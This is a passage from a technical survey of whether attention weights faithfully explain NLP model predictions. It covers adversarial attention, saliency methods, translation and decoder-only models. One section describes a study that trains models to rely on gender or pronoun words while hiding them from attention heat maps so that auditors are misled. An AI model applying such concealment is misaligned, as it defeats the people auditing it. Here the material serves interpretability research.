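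This can happen because the final layer is linear until it applies $\sigma$. In effect, it gives each hidden state its own score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, and averages the scores using the attention weights. Suppose the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both score −5, because the LSTM has spread the reviewer's opinion across the text, and the one at "movie" scores −1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of −4.6, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.01. Swapping the first two weights moves most of the attention from "waste" to "was", a distance of 0.31, but leaves the average at −4.6.

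Longer texts leave even more freedom to change the weights. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, and the classifier reduces them to a single number. The new weights only have to add up to 1 and produce roughly the right average, so they can vary in about 177 independent directions.

Attention did better when a few words determined the prediction. When the model predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and very different weights that preserved it were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suspect that the model needs to attend to a handful of words that are strong evidence of diabetes. The CNN questions were also hard to manipulate by shuffling, probably because they have many possible answers instead of two.

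One of the question-answering examples is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it seems. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model attended to the second "garden", and the search moved its attention to the first. The answer barely changed, but both positions contain the correct word.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a related result, that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a transformer's attention head. In BERT, each value vector that a head combines has 64 numbers, so a given output and the requirement that weights add up to 1 place only 65 constraints on the weights. If a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many valid sets of weights generally satisfy them. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights only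 kept the final prediction nearly the same.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the rest *effective attention*. In BERT's middle layers, this eliminated a large peak of attention on the marker that separates sentences. But the corrected weights can be negative, so they are no longer probabilities. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps them as probabilities.

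The proof treats the weights as if they could be chosen freely, but the model has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that this computation matters, and that whether the output determines the weights depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already raised much the same objection to the experiments on classifiers.

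### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero instead of moving them, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. This test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because it checks only whether attention identifies the important hidden states, regardless of which words those states contain.

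Serrano and Smith trained 24 models on four datasets to predict the topics of Yahoo Answers questions or the ratings of films, Amazon products and Yelp businesses. Half of the models had one attention layer over all the words in a document. The other half combined the words into sentence vectors and then applied attention to those vectors. For each design, they tried a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby words or sentences, and no encoder.

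The highest weight usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision and removing a random sentence didn't in 8% to 12% of documents. The reverse happened in 1% to 3%. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread out. If several sentences of a question each show that it is about sport, removing any one of them can leave the label unchanged. An unchanged label therefore doesn't prove that the removed sentence contributed nothing to the original decision.

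They therefore went on removing items, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. For comparison, they removed items in three other orders: random, by the decision's gradient with respect to each weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

The attention order usually changed the decision with fewer removals than the random order, but with more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In some recurrent models that attended to individual words, the decision did not change until nearly everything had been removed, even though attention appeared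 to concentrate on a few words.

In models without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item with the highest attention changed more decisions than removing the item with the highest gradient. The gradient's overall lead must therefore come largely from documents where several items had to be removed to change the decision.

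Tests like this can favour whichever method resembles them. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) evaluated three importance methods on a sentiment classifier and could make any of them come out best by changing how they removed words. Serrano and Smith's gradient estimates the effect of changing an attention weight, which is close to what their test does, so the gradient probably had an unfair advantage as a measure of importance in general.

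Their narrower conclusion holds despite this criticism. If the gradient order changes the decision after five removals and the attention order takes fifty, the attention order does not pick out a much smaller set that was enough to change the decision, however that set was found. This is good evidence against treating the top few weights as what a decision depends on, at least in recurrent models.

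### Four tests of attention as the model computes it

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in August 2019. Their main objection was that one can't freely swap a trained model's attention weights, because the attention mechanism is trained together with the rest of the model and each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the rest of the model and chose new ones separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would compute those weights. They acknowledged in their own paper that the attention mechanism might score the alternative weights as unlikely.

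Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take account of how models get their weights, and tried them on LSTM classifiers for six of the same two-label tasks.

In their first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the model with equal attention weights instead of learned ones. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It fell by less than 0.01 on the other three tasks, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They excluded the two news tasks and kept sentence sentiment as a borderline case.

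This weakens part of the earlier evidence, since shuffling weights that the model doesn't need should change little. Much of the 2019 dispute concerned models that barely used their attention. Neely and colleagues later ran the same check on other models and datasets. Equal weights lowered their LSTM's accuracy by less than 0.01 on all five of their tasks, including IMDb. DistilBERT's accuracy fell much more on tasks that compare two sentences, from 0.871 to 0.770 on SNLI and from 0.779 to 0.599 on MultiNLI, a similar dataset.

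For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight more times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. It varied surprisingly little on sentence sentiment but a great deal on texts without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those texts are less impressive. If ordinary retraining changes the heat map that much, one model's attention is also an unreliable way to learn about diabetes from the data. This doesn't settle whether the heat map describes that one model.

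The third test gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model, which processes each word separately and then combines the words using the weights it is given. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should improve the simpler model's predictions. The table shows F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
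| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

On all four tasks, the LSTM's weights beat the ones the simple model learned itself, though only slightly on SST. The LSTM's weights clearly aren't arbitrary. But the test measures whether they pick out words useful for predicting the label, and a model could base its own prediction on something else.

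The fourth test was the repaired version of Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire second model, the *adversary*, to match the original model's predictions while computing different attention weights. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD is the distance between their predictions, which with two labels is the difference in the probability of the positive one. KL is another measure of how different the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes them apart. The adversary has to compute its weights from one set of parameters that works for every text, so it can't choose them one text at a time.

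Wiegreffe and Pinter found such a model for every task. Its attention differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69, and its F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's. The next table shows the results when they trained for a larger difference in attention, with $\lambda$ at 0.001, and then gave the adversary's attention weights to the simple model.

| Task | Original model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | Distance between their attention | Simple model's F1 with the adversary's weights |
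|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.700 |

The adversary lost much accuracy only on the diabetes task, which fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention works best there. On IMDb, it classified reviews as well as the original model did, with almost entirely different attention. These results support Jain and Wallace more than the title *Attention is not not Explanation* suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge confirming that alternative weights exist for some tasks, but they also found that the original search made the weights seem much easier to change than they are.

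Wiegreffe and Pinter put more stress on the last column. Except on the anaemia task, the simple model performed poorly with the adversary's weights, often worse than with equal weights. They take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words that an adversary can't easily replace.

Another possible explanation for the IMDb result is that the adversary's LSTM stored the reviewer's opinion in the hidden states of unimportant words and attended to those states. Its weights would then correctly identify the hidden states it used but be useless to a model that sees only the words. In that case, the test detected the difference between hidden states and words that had already concerned Jain and Wallace.

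### The case for saliency methods

In 2020, Bastings and Filippova questioned the effort to defend attention as an explanation. They observed that in most of these papers the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user is a developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. *Input saliency methods* are designed for this purpose and, unlike attention weights, usually take account of the whole computation from the input words to the prediction.

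The simplest such method they discuss, *gradient × input*, scores word $i$ as

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the word's input vector and $f(x)$ is the model's score for the label. The gradient alone measures *sensitivity*, or how much the output would change if the input did. Multiplying by the input estimates what the word contributed. If $f(x) = 3x$ and $x$ happens to be 0, the output is sensitive to $x$ but $x$ has contributed nothing.

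Gradients can shrink to almost nothing when a model is very confident, even at words that made it confident. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient at $m$ points between a blank input $b$ and the real one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\Big) \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

Some other methods pass the prediction score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Others erase words and measure the effect. Reading attention weights takes less computation, but gradient × input needs only one extra backward pass and about one line of code.

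Attention seems an odd starting point for a developer who wants to know which words mattered, particularly when researchers keep using gradients to check it. But Bastings and Filippova don't recommend a particular saliency method, and the methods can disagree badly. Neely and colleagues' results on DistilBERT, published the following year, include several incompatible rankings of the same words.

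Some saliency methods have also failed basic checks. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes experiments on image classifiers in which researchers randomised a model's parameters or trained it on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods tested fully passed. The others could produce sensible-looking pictures for a network that had learned nothing useful. Bastings and Filippova also mention reliability problems and add that erasing words can change a prediction simply because the damaged text looks unlike anything in the training data. They also doubt that one score per word can ever explain much about why a deep network reached its decision.

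They acknowledge that attention may be useful for other purposes, and cite a study in which people did a task faster with attention trained on human labels than with ordinary attention.

### What an alternative explanation can disprove

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides *an* explanation and was never meant to provide the only one. When a classifier puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the hidden state at "waste", it used that weight to compute its prediction, even if other weights would have produced the same prediction.

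The alternative weights do refute a stronger claim. Someone who says "the model called the review negative because it attended to 'waste'" may mean that the model would have decided otherwise if it had attended to other words. Alternative weights that produce the same prediction show that this is false for that review. Many attention heat maps are easy to read this way, and Jain and Wallace are right to warn against it, although their title claims more than their experiments show.

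Testing whole models instead of single sets of weights doesn't remove the difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg traced each side's argument to an unstated assumption. Jain and Wallace's search depends on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and the adversarial training depends on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful, particularly with only two labels. As Ju and colleagues point out, even completely random reasoning would then give the same answer half the time. The adversary is also a different model from the original, so each model's attention could be a faithful account of its own workings.

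Jacovi and Goldberg also think that counterexamples are too easy to find, because any explanation simplifies what the model did. The 2019 results look more informative as evidence of how well attention explains predictions in different settings. Attention tracked importance fairly well in models that processed each word without context and on diabetes cases with a few decisive words, but much less well when an LSTM had spread the evidence across words.

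The verdict also depends on what an explanation is meant to do. If it only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations is no objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the right test of plausibility would be to ask people, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. If an explanation has to identify which inputs led to the prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the existence of very different weights is a real problem.

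An explanation that correctly identifies the inputs a model relied on may still look absurd to readers. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about passages. When they replaced the questions with blanks, the model gave the same answer 64% of the time. For many of those answers, a heat map that puts little weight on the question could be correct.

No experiment of this kind can prove that attention is faithful or unfaithful in general, because nobody has an independent record of why the models made their predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either view.

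The dispute is even weaker evidence that a source pointer is better. The 2021 summariser doesn't use its pointer's predictions to write, so shuffling the pointer's probabilities wouldn't change the summary. The pointer therefore fails Jain and Wallace's second requirement more completely than attention does. It might do better on their first requirement if deleting the sentence it points to changed the summary more than deleting others, but its developers didn't test this.

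## Attention in translation and other text generation

Attention was first used in machine translation, where its purpose is clearer than in classification. A translation model may write "ferry" at one step and "Tuesday" at another, and attention lets it draw on different source words each time. A classifier produces only one label for a whole review, so the 2019 experiments on classifiers may have studied attention where it matters least.

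### Attention as a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, made this argument and tested it. In their recurrent classifiers, the attention weight on word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot c)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot c)}, \qquad u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the word's hidden state and $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned parameters. Apart from the division that makes the weights add up to 1, the weight depends only on the word's own hidden state. Vashishth and colleagues point out that this makes attention a kind of *gate*, a component that scales a vector according to the vector's own contents. The encoder could get a similar effect by making $h_i$ larger or smaller, which may be why many classifiers do nearly as well without learned weights.

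In a task with two texts, the attention weight on a word in one text also depends on the other text. In translation, the weight on a source word depends on the decoder's state at the current step, so attention, unlike a gate, can give the same word a high weight at one step and a low one at the next.

To see how much this matters, the team gave words equal weights, either in both training and testing or only in testing. They also shuffled the learned weights in testing. The table shows accuracy for the first three tasks and, for English-to-German translation, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

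| Task | Learned weights | Equal in training and testing | Equal in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Translating image captions | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Translating news commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

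The SNLI result is less impressive than it looks. SNLI has three labels, so 33.9% is about what guessing would achieve. In this model, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects only the weights. When the weights are made equal, the second sentence has no effect on the output, so the model has to guess. DistilBERT, which can combine the two sentences even with equal weights, lost only ten points in Neely and colleagues' version of this test.

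Translation is a better test because, with equal weights, the decoder receives the same average of the source at every step and has to track its place without help from attention. A model trained with equal weights kept two thirds of its BLEU score on captions but less than a third on news. Shuffling the learned weights ruined both translations, so which positions get the weight clearly matters. These results still don't show whether a word with a weight of 0.6 contributed twice as much as one with 0.3.

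Vashishth and colleagues also go too far in concluding from the gate argument that attention weights over a single text don't reflect the reasoning behind a classifier's prediction. A gate that shuts out most of a text can greatly affect the prediction. The diabetes classifier from the 2019 dispute took a single text as input, and changing its attention often changed its predictions. The argument doesn't apply to transformers, because each token's attention weights depend on its own query as well as on the words it attends to. When the team shuffled BERT's attention weights, accuracy fell substantially even when the input was a single text.

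The team also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. On IMDb, people judged them relevant in 84% of examples with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights. Shuffling the weights only reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 84%, however. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about very short stories, it reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

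Vashishth and colleagues take this as evidence that attention reflects the model's reasoning when a task involves two texts. But the annotators could judge only whether the words looked relevant, which is a test of plausibility, and they didn't look at any translations.

### Words that don't come from the source

A translation model uses the words it has already produced, as well as the source, to choose each new word. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the attention of a German–English model and found that it still produced 68% of the function words it had produced before, such as "of" and "the", but only 21% of the content words.

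Two years later, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned this into a score. They altered the attention at each step by setting the highest weight to zero, making all the weights equal, or shuffling them several times. A word passes if each of these three changes makes the model write a different word. In one Czech example, the model attends to "sto", meaning "hundred", as it writes "century", but the word fails because the model still writes "century" when it gives "sto" no attention.

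They then added a loss term that trains the model to depend on its attention. The term is $\log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \tilde\alpha)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the word the model chose, $x$ is the source and $\tilde\alpha$ denotes the altered weights. Minimising it makes the chosen word less likely when the attention is altered.

| Model | Content words that pass | Function words that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Czech–English, ordinary training | 78% | 33% |
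| Czech–English, added loss | 89% | 82% |
| German–English, ordinary training | 76% | 32% |
| German–English, added loss | 89% | 86% |

Translation quality, measured by BLEU, rose slightly, from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the added loss stops the decoder from relying too much on what it has already generated.

The improvement in the pass rate is harder to interpret, because the model trained on the same alterations that the score uses. Equalizing or shuffling the weights also disrupts the whole source at once, so a word that changes depends on attention, but not necessarily on the source word with the highest weight. Removing only the highest weight is a more specific test, and with ordinary training it changed 81% to 83% of content words and about 45% of function words. At least for content words, attention did much better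 here than in most of the classifiers.

Training models to concentrate their attention weights on fewer words did not raise the pass rate for content words, which stayed the same in German and fell from 78% to 73% in Czech. A heat map that highlights one word is easier to read than a blurry one, but it may be no more faithful.

These models were recurrent and had a single attention head. Moradi and colleagues expected larger models to do worse, because a decoder that is better at predicting the next word needs less information from the source.

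Summarisation may also be harder than translation. A translated word usually has a counterpart in the source, but *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) notes that the correspondence is less clear in a summary. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues found in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019) that some heads in a summariser specialise in particular kinds of syntax or meaning. Averaging all the heads mixes these specialised heads with the others, which might be one reason averaged attention did so poorly at finding the source sentences for Suhara and Alikaniotis's news summaries.

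### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the hidden words get half the attention, the penalty is 0.69. If they get 1%, it is only 0.01. For models with several heads, the team penalised either the average over heads or the head with the most attention on the hidden words, in case an auditor checked the heads one by one.

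One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM was 96.4% accurate and gave gender words 50.3% of its attention, although they made up 6.5% of the text. Without those words, its accuracy was 93.3%. With the penalty, the words' share of attention fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

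Gender added only three points of accuracy in that task, but in another the labels came directly from the pronouns. The LSTM got 63.3% right without pronouns. With the pronouns included and a penalty on attention to them, it got 100% right while giving them less than a millionth of one percent of its attention. The method did worse on film reviews with an irrelevant sentence added, where penalizing attention to the review cut the LSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%.

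Pruthi and colleagues then tried recurrent models that generate sequences. They penalised attention to the source token that each output token came from. For translation, they used an automatic word aligner to find that token. The table gives accuracy for copying and reversing, BLEU for English–German translation, and, in brackets, the share of attention on the correct source tokens.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Mild penalty | Strong penalty |
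|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 99.9 (98.8%) | 100.0 (27.3%) | 92.9 (0.02%) |
| Reversing a sequence | 100.0 (94.1%) | 100.0 (27.6%) | 99.8 (0.01%) |
| Translation | 24.4 (20.6%) | 23.7 (7.0%) | 20.6 (1.1%) |

Reversal is the clearest case, because only one input token determines each output token. The strongly penalised model predicted almost every token correctly, although its attention heat map was almost entirely wrong. The strong penalty hurt performance more in translation, where it lowered BLEU by 3.8 points. The model still scored higher than one with equal attention weights (18.5) and one with no attention (14.9).

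In the human test, three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary attention scored 3.00 and the misleading, penalised attention scored 2.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial attention scored 1.00 because it usually put all its weight on one uninformative word. The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

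The experiment shows that attention can mislead, but not that it usually does. Someone had to choose the words and penalize the model for attending to them. Without the penalty, the LSTM put half its attention on gender words, and the students were rightly suspicious of most of its predictions. An auditor who doesn't know how a company trained its model can't accept a harmless-looking heat map as proof, but a developer who trained the model without such a penalty has less to worry about.

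A source pointer would be even easier to manipulate, because a developer could retrain the 2021 summariser's two pointer layers to select any sentence they liked without changing the summary.

### States that already mix many words

When Pruthi and colleagues set the penalised LSTM's attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because the encoder had already copied the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A simpler penalised model couldn't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned to make the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny attention weight was enough.

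Ordinary encoders also mix words, without any penalty, and a transformer does so in every layer. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much this mixing matters in transformers that transcribe and translate speech. The paper studied *cross-attention*, the decoder's attention to the encoder's output.

For each output token, the team masked random parts of the audio 20,000 times and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. This gave a saliency map of the moments that mattered. They made a second map by masking the encoder's output vectors instead. The decoder attends to these vectors directly, so mixing inside the encoder can't cause a mismatch between cross-attention and the second map. The table shows the Pearson correlation of each map with cross-attention, averaged over heads and layers.

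| Model and task | Correlation with audio map | Correlation with encoder-output map |
|---|---|---|
| Small English-only model, English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| Large model, English transcription | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Large model, English to Italian | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Large model, Italian transcription | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| Large model, Italian to English | 0.492 | 0.633 |

The correlations rise in every row, so mixing accounts for part of the mismatch. But attention still doesn't match the importance of the vectors it weights, probably in part because the value vectors vary in length.

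Papi and colleagues describe cross-attention as capturing about 50% of the relevance of the audio input and at best 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These figures are correlations treated as percentages. Squaring them, the usual way to convert a correlation into a share of variance, gives roughly a third for the audio and 27% to 56% for the encoder's output. "Half explanation" therefore slightly overstates how much cross-attention explains, although the saliency maps are also only estimates of what the model used.

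In the English-only model, the average over the last layer's heads had a correlation of 0.588 with the audio map, while no single head exceeded 0.521. Producing the transcripts and attention weights for the test set with this model took about two and a half minutes, compared with about 27 hours for the saliency maps. Papi and colleagues recommend attention as a supplementary clue, not a substitute for saliency.

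### Attention on uninformative tokens

In translation, much of the attention goes to tokens that have no bearing on the next word. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) linked each output word of a German–English transformer to the source word that received the most attention. In the best layer, about 60% of the mistakes linked a word to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker.

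They found that the end marker's value vector was almost zero in every head. The decoder adds the result of attention to a vector that represents the translation so far, so attending to the marker adds almost nothing from the source. In their example, the model attends heavily to the end of the source when it is about to write "gentlemen" after "ladies and". Small random changes to the input vectors confirm that this prediction depends largely on the English words already written. When they trained the model five times, it used the end marker this way in some runs and the full stop in others.

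Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that attention is useful for interpreting translation models because even its apparent mistakes show when a word came from the earlier output. This seems right, but a reader needs to know which token has the near-zero vector. Attention can also look worse than it is when compared with word-by-word alignments. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, found that the two differ because attention also covers context words that affect the translation.

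The 2021 summariser's pointer has to select a source sentence at every step, even when the model doesn't need the source, as when it writes "gentlemen" after "ladies and". An attention head that puts 0.95 of its weight on an empty token may describe such a step better than a pointer that selects a sentence with high confidence.

In decoder-only models, the first token usually plays this role. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can attend to the first one, but no other token can change the first one's vector. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much more when they removed the marker at the start of the prompt, which supports their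 argument that attention on the first token limits mixing.

Researchers disagree about whether these tokens are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that they carry global information that shapes the output. The first token of a prompt can't contain information about the source that follows it, but later tokens could.

Deleting the first token from an attention heat map and rescaling the other weights can make a head that does almost nothing look as important as one that copies a name. Suppose a head puts 0.98 on the first token and 0.01 on each of two words. After rescaling, each word has a weight of 0.5.

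### A test on decoder-only models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares last-layer attention with gradients and other importance measures on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The experiments randomly blank out input tokens, with probabilities based on each measure's scores, and record how the next-token probabilities change. One test keeps high-scoring tokens and checks whether the prediction holds, while the other removes them and checks whether it changes.

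Earlier tests of this kind were flawed because they let measures with higher scores keep more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores had beaten attention 0.132 to 0.052 on the first test, but they kept 80 words on average while attention kept 17. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every measure kept the same expected number of words.

After this correction, attention did better than random scores at finding tokens that preserve the prediction, and about as well as most gradient methods. On the removal test, its average over five datasets was close to that of random scores (0.507 against 0.499 for one model, and 0.768 against 0.779 for the other).

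Those averages combine classification with generation, and attention did better on generation. On questions about why things happened in a story, it scored 0.632 and 0.754 on the removal test for the two models, compared with 0.592 and 0.622 for random scores. It tied for the best result on one model and was within 0.002 of the best on the other. When the models wrote biographies, attention also beat random scores, though other methods did clearly better. On the sentiment of single sentences, it did worse than random scores for both models. This is consistent with attention being more informative when a model is writing, but two generation datasets are weak evidence.

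None of the measures had a large advantage. Huang and Chan report that the measures generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. They don't know whether this is because the models need that much context or because the measures rank the top words badly. They also used only one layer's attention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging heads is unreliable too, but that attention works much better when the weight given to each head is learned from ablations.

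## Four ways to train a model on marked evidence

The 2021 answer summariser learns to predict its source sentence, but it doesn't use the prediction when it writes. Other systems learn from evidence labels too, and some tie the evidence more closely to the text. A model can write out its evidence after its answer, judge each passage as a side task, learn to direct its attention to the evidence, or select passages first and then write from them. We can compare these designs by imagining that the pointer to the evidence is changed while the model is running. If the text could still come out the same, the model didn't need the pointer to produce it.

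### Writing sentence numbers after the answer

An encoder-decoder model can learn to write an answer and then copy out a supporting sentence as evidence. But nothing forces it to copy accurately, and such models sometimes invent a quotation to justify a wrong answer. *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) prevents invented quotations by putting a marker (S1, S2 and so on) before each sentence of the source and training the decoder to write the markers instead of copying the sentences. For the question "Is Sanskrit the first language of the world?", the decoder learns to write "False", followed by S2 and S3. A program then looks up those sentences, so the reader always sees real text from the source.

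The evidence labels need no separate loss here because the sentence numbers are part of the text the model learns to produce. For long sources, the encoder processes the text in chunks and the decoder attends to all of them together, a design called *Fusion-in-Decoder*.

The team used five datasets in which people had marked the supporting sentences. The table compares quoting with numbering when the model reads a single chunk. Evidence F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and marked sentences.

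| Task | Evidence F1, quoting | Evidence F1, numbering | Accuracy, quoting | Accuracy, numbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 46.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30.0 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Results of clinical trials | 14.8 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 67.2 | 72.3 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 71.0 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 92.7 |

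Numbering improved the evidence on every task but barely changed answer accuracy, except on BoolQ. Reading more of the source mattered more for clinical trials, where it raised evidence F1 from 29.4 to 49.8 and accuracy from 63.3 to 74.1.

These scores measure agreement with human marks and, if anything, understate how often the chosen sentences support the answer. Lakhotia and colleagues examined 50 BoolQ examples in which the model's evidence didn't match the marks exactly. In 44% of them, the model had chosen at least some unmarked sentences that were adequate by themselves. The model cites sentences by number, so it can't invent a quotation, but in 4% of the examples it gave the number of a sentence that wasn't in the input.

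The model writes its answer before any sentence number, so changing the numbers can't change the answer. Lakhotia and colleagues present the evidence as a way to help users verify a prediction after the model has made it. In one of their tests on film reviews, a model trained on a quarter of the data got 50% of the reviews right, no better than guessing between two labels. Its evidence F1 was still 50.8, compared with 66.7 for the full training set. The model had apparently learned to find sentences that express an opinion without learning to tell whether the opinion was favourable.

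Generating the sentence numbers before the answer would let them influence it. But the decoder could still use the whole source, so the answer wouldn't have to depend on the cited sentences.

### Judging passages as a side task

Retrieval-augmented models often receive passages that contain the correct answer but no evidence for it. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, 2021) gives the example question "who developed the first periodic table with 8 columns". The dataset's answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. One retrieved passage mentions Mendeleev, but it describes John Newlands as the person who sorted the elements into eight groups. A model trained only on correct answers gets no signal that this passage is poor evidence.

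Asai and colleagues therefore added a second decoder to a Fusion-in-Decoder model. It reads the encoder's vectors for one passage at a time and predicts whether the passage contains evidence. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} - \lambda \sum_i \log p(e_i \mid q, p_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the next-token loss for the answer, $q$ is the question, $p_i$ is a passage and $e_i$ is its label. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for questions and dialogue and 0.1 for fact checking. Both decoders read from the same encoder, so training the second one also changes the vectors that the first uses to write.

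Few datasets have labels for every passage, so the team had to produce them. They trained an ordinary generator and ran it repeatedly, removing one passage each time. If the generator answers a question correctly except when passage 7 is missing, passage 7 counts as evidence. If it answers correctly only when passage 7 is missing, that passage counts as misleading.

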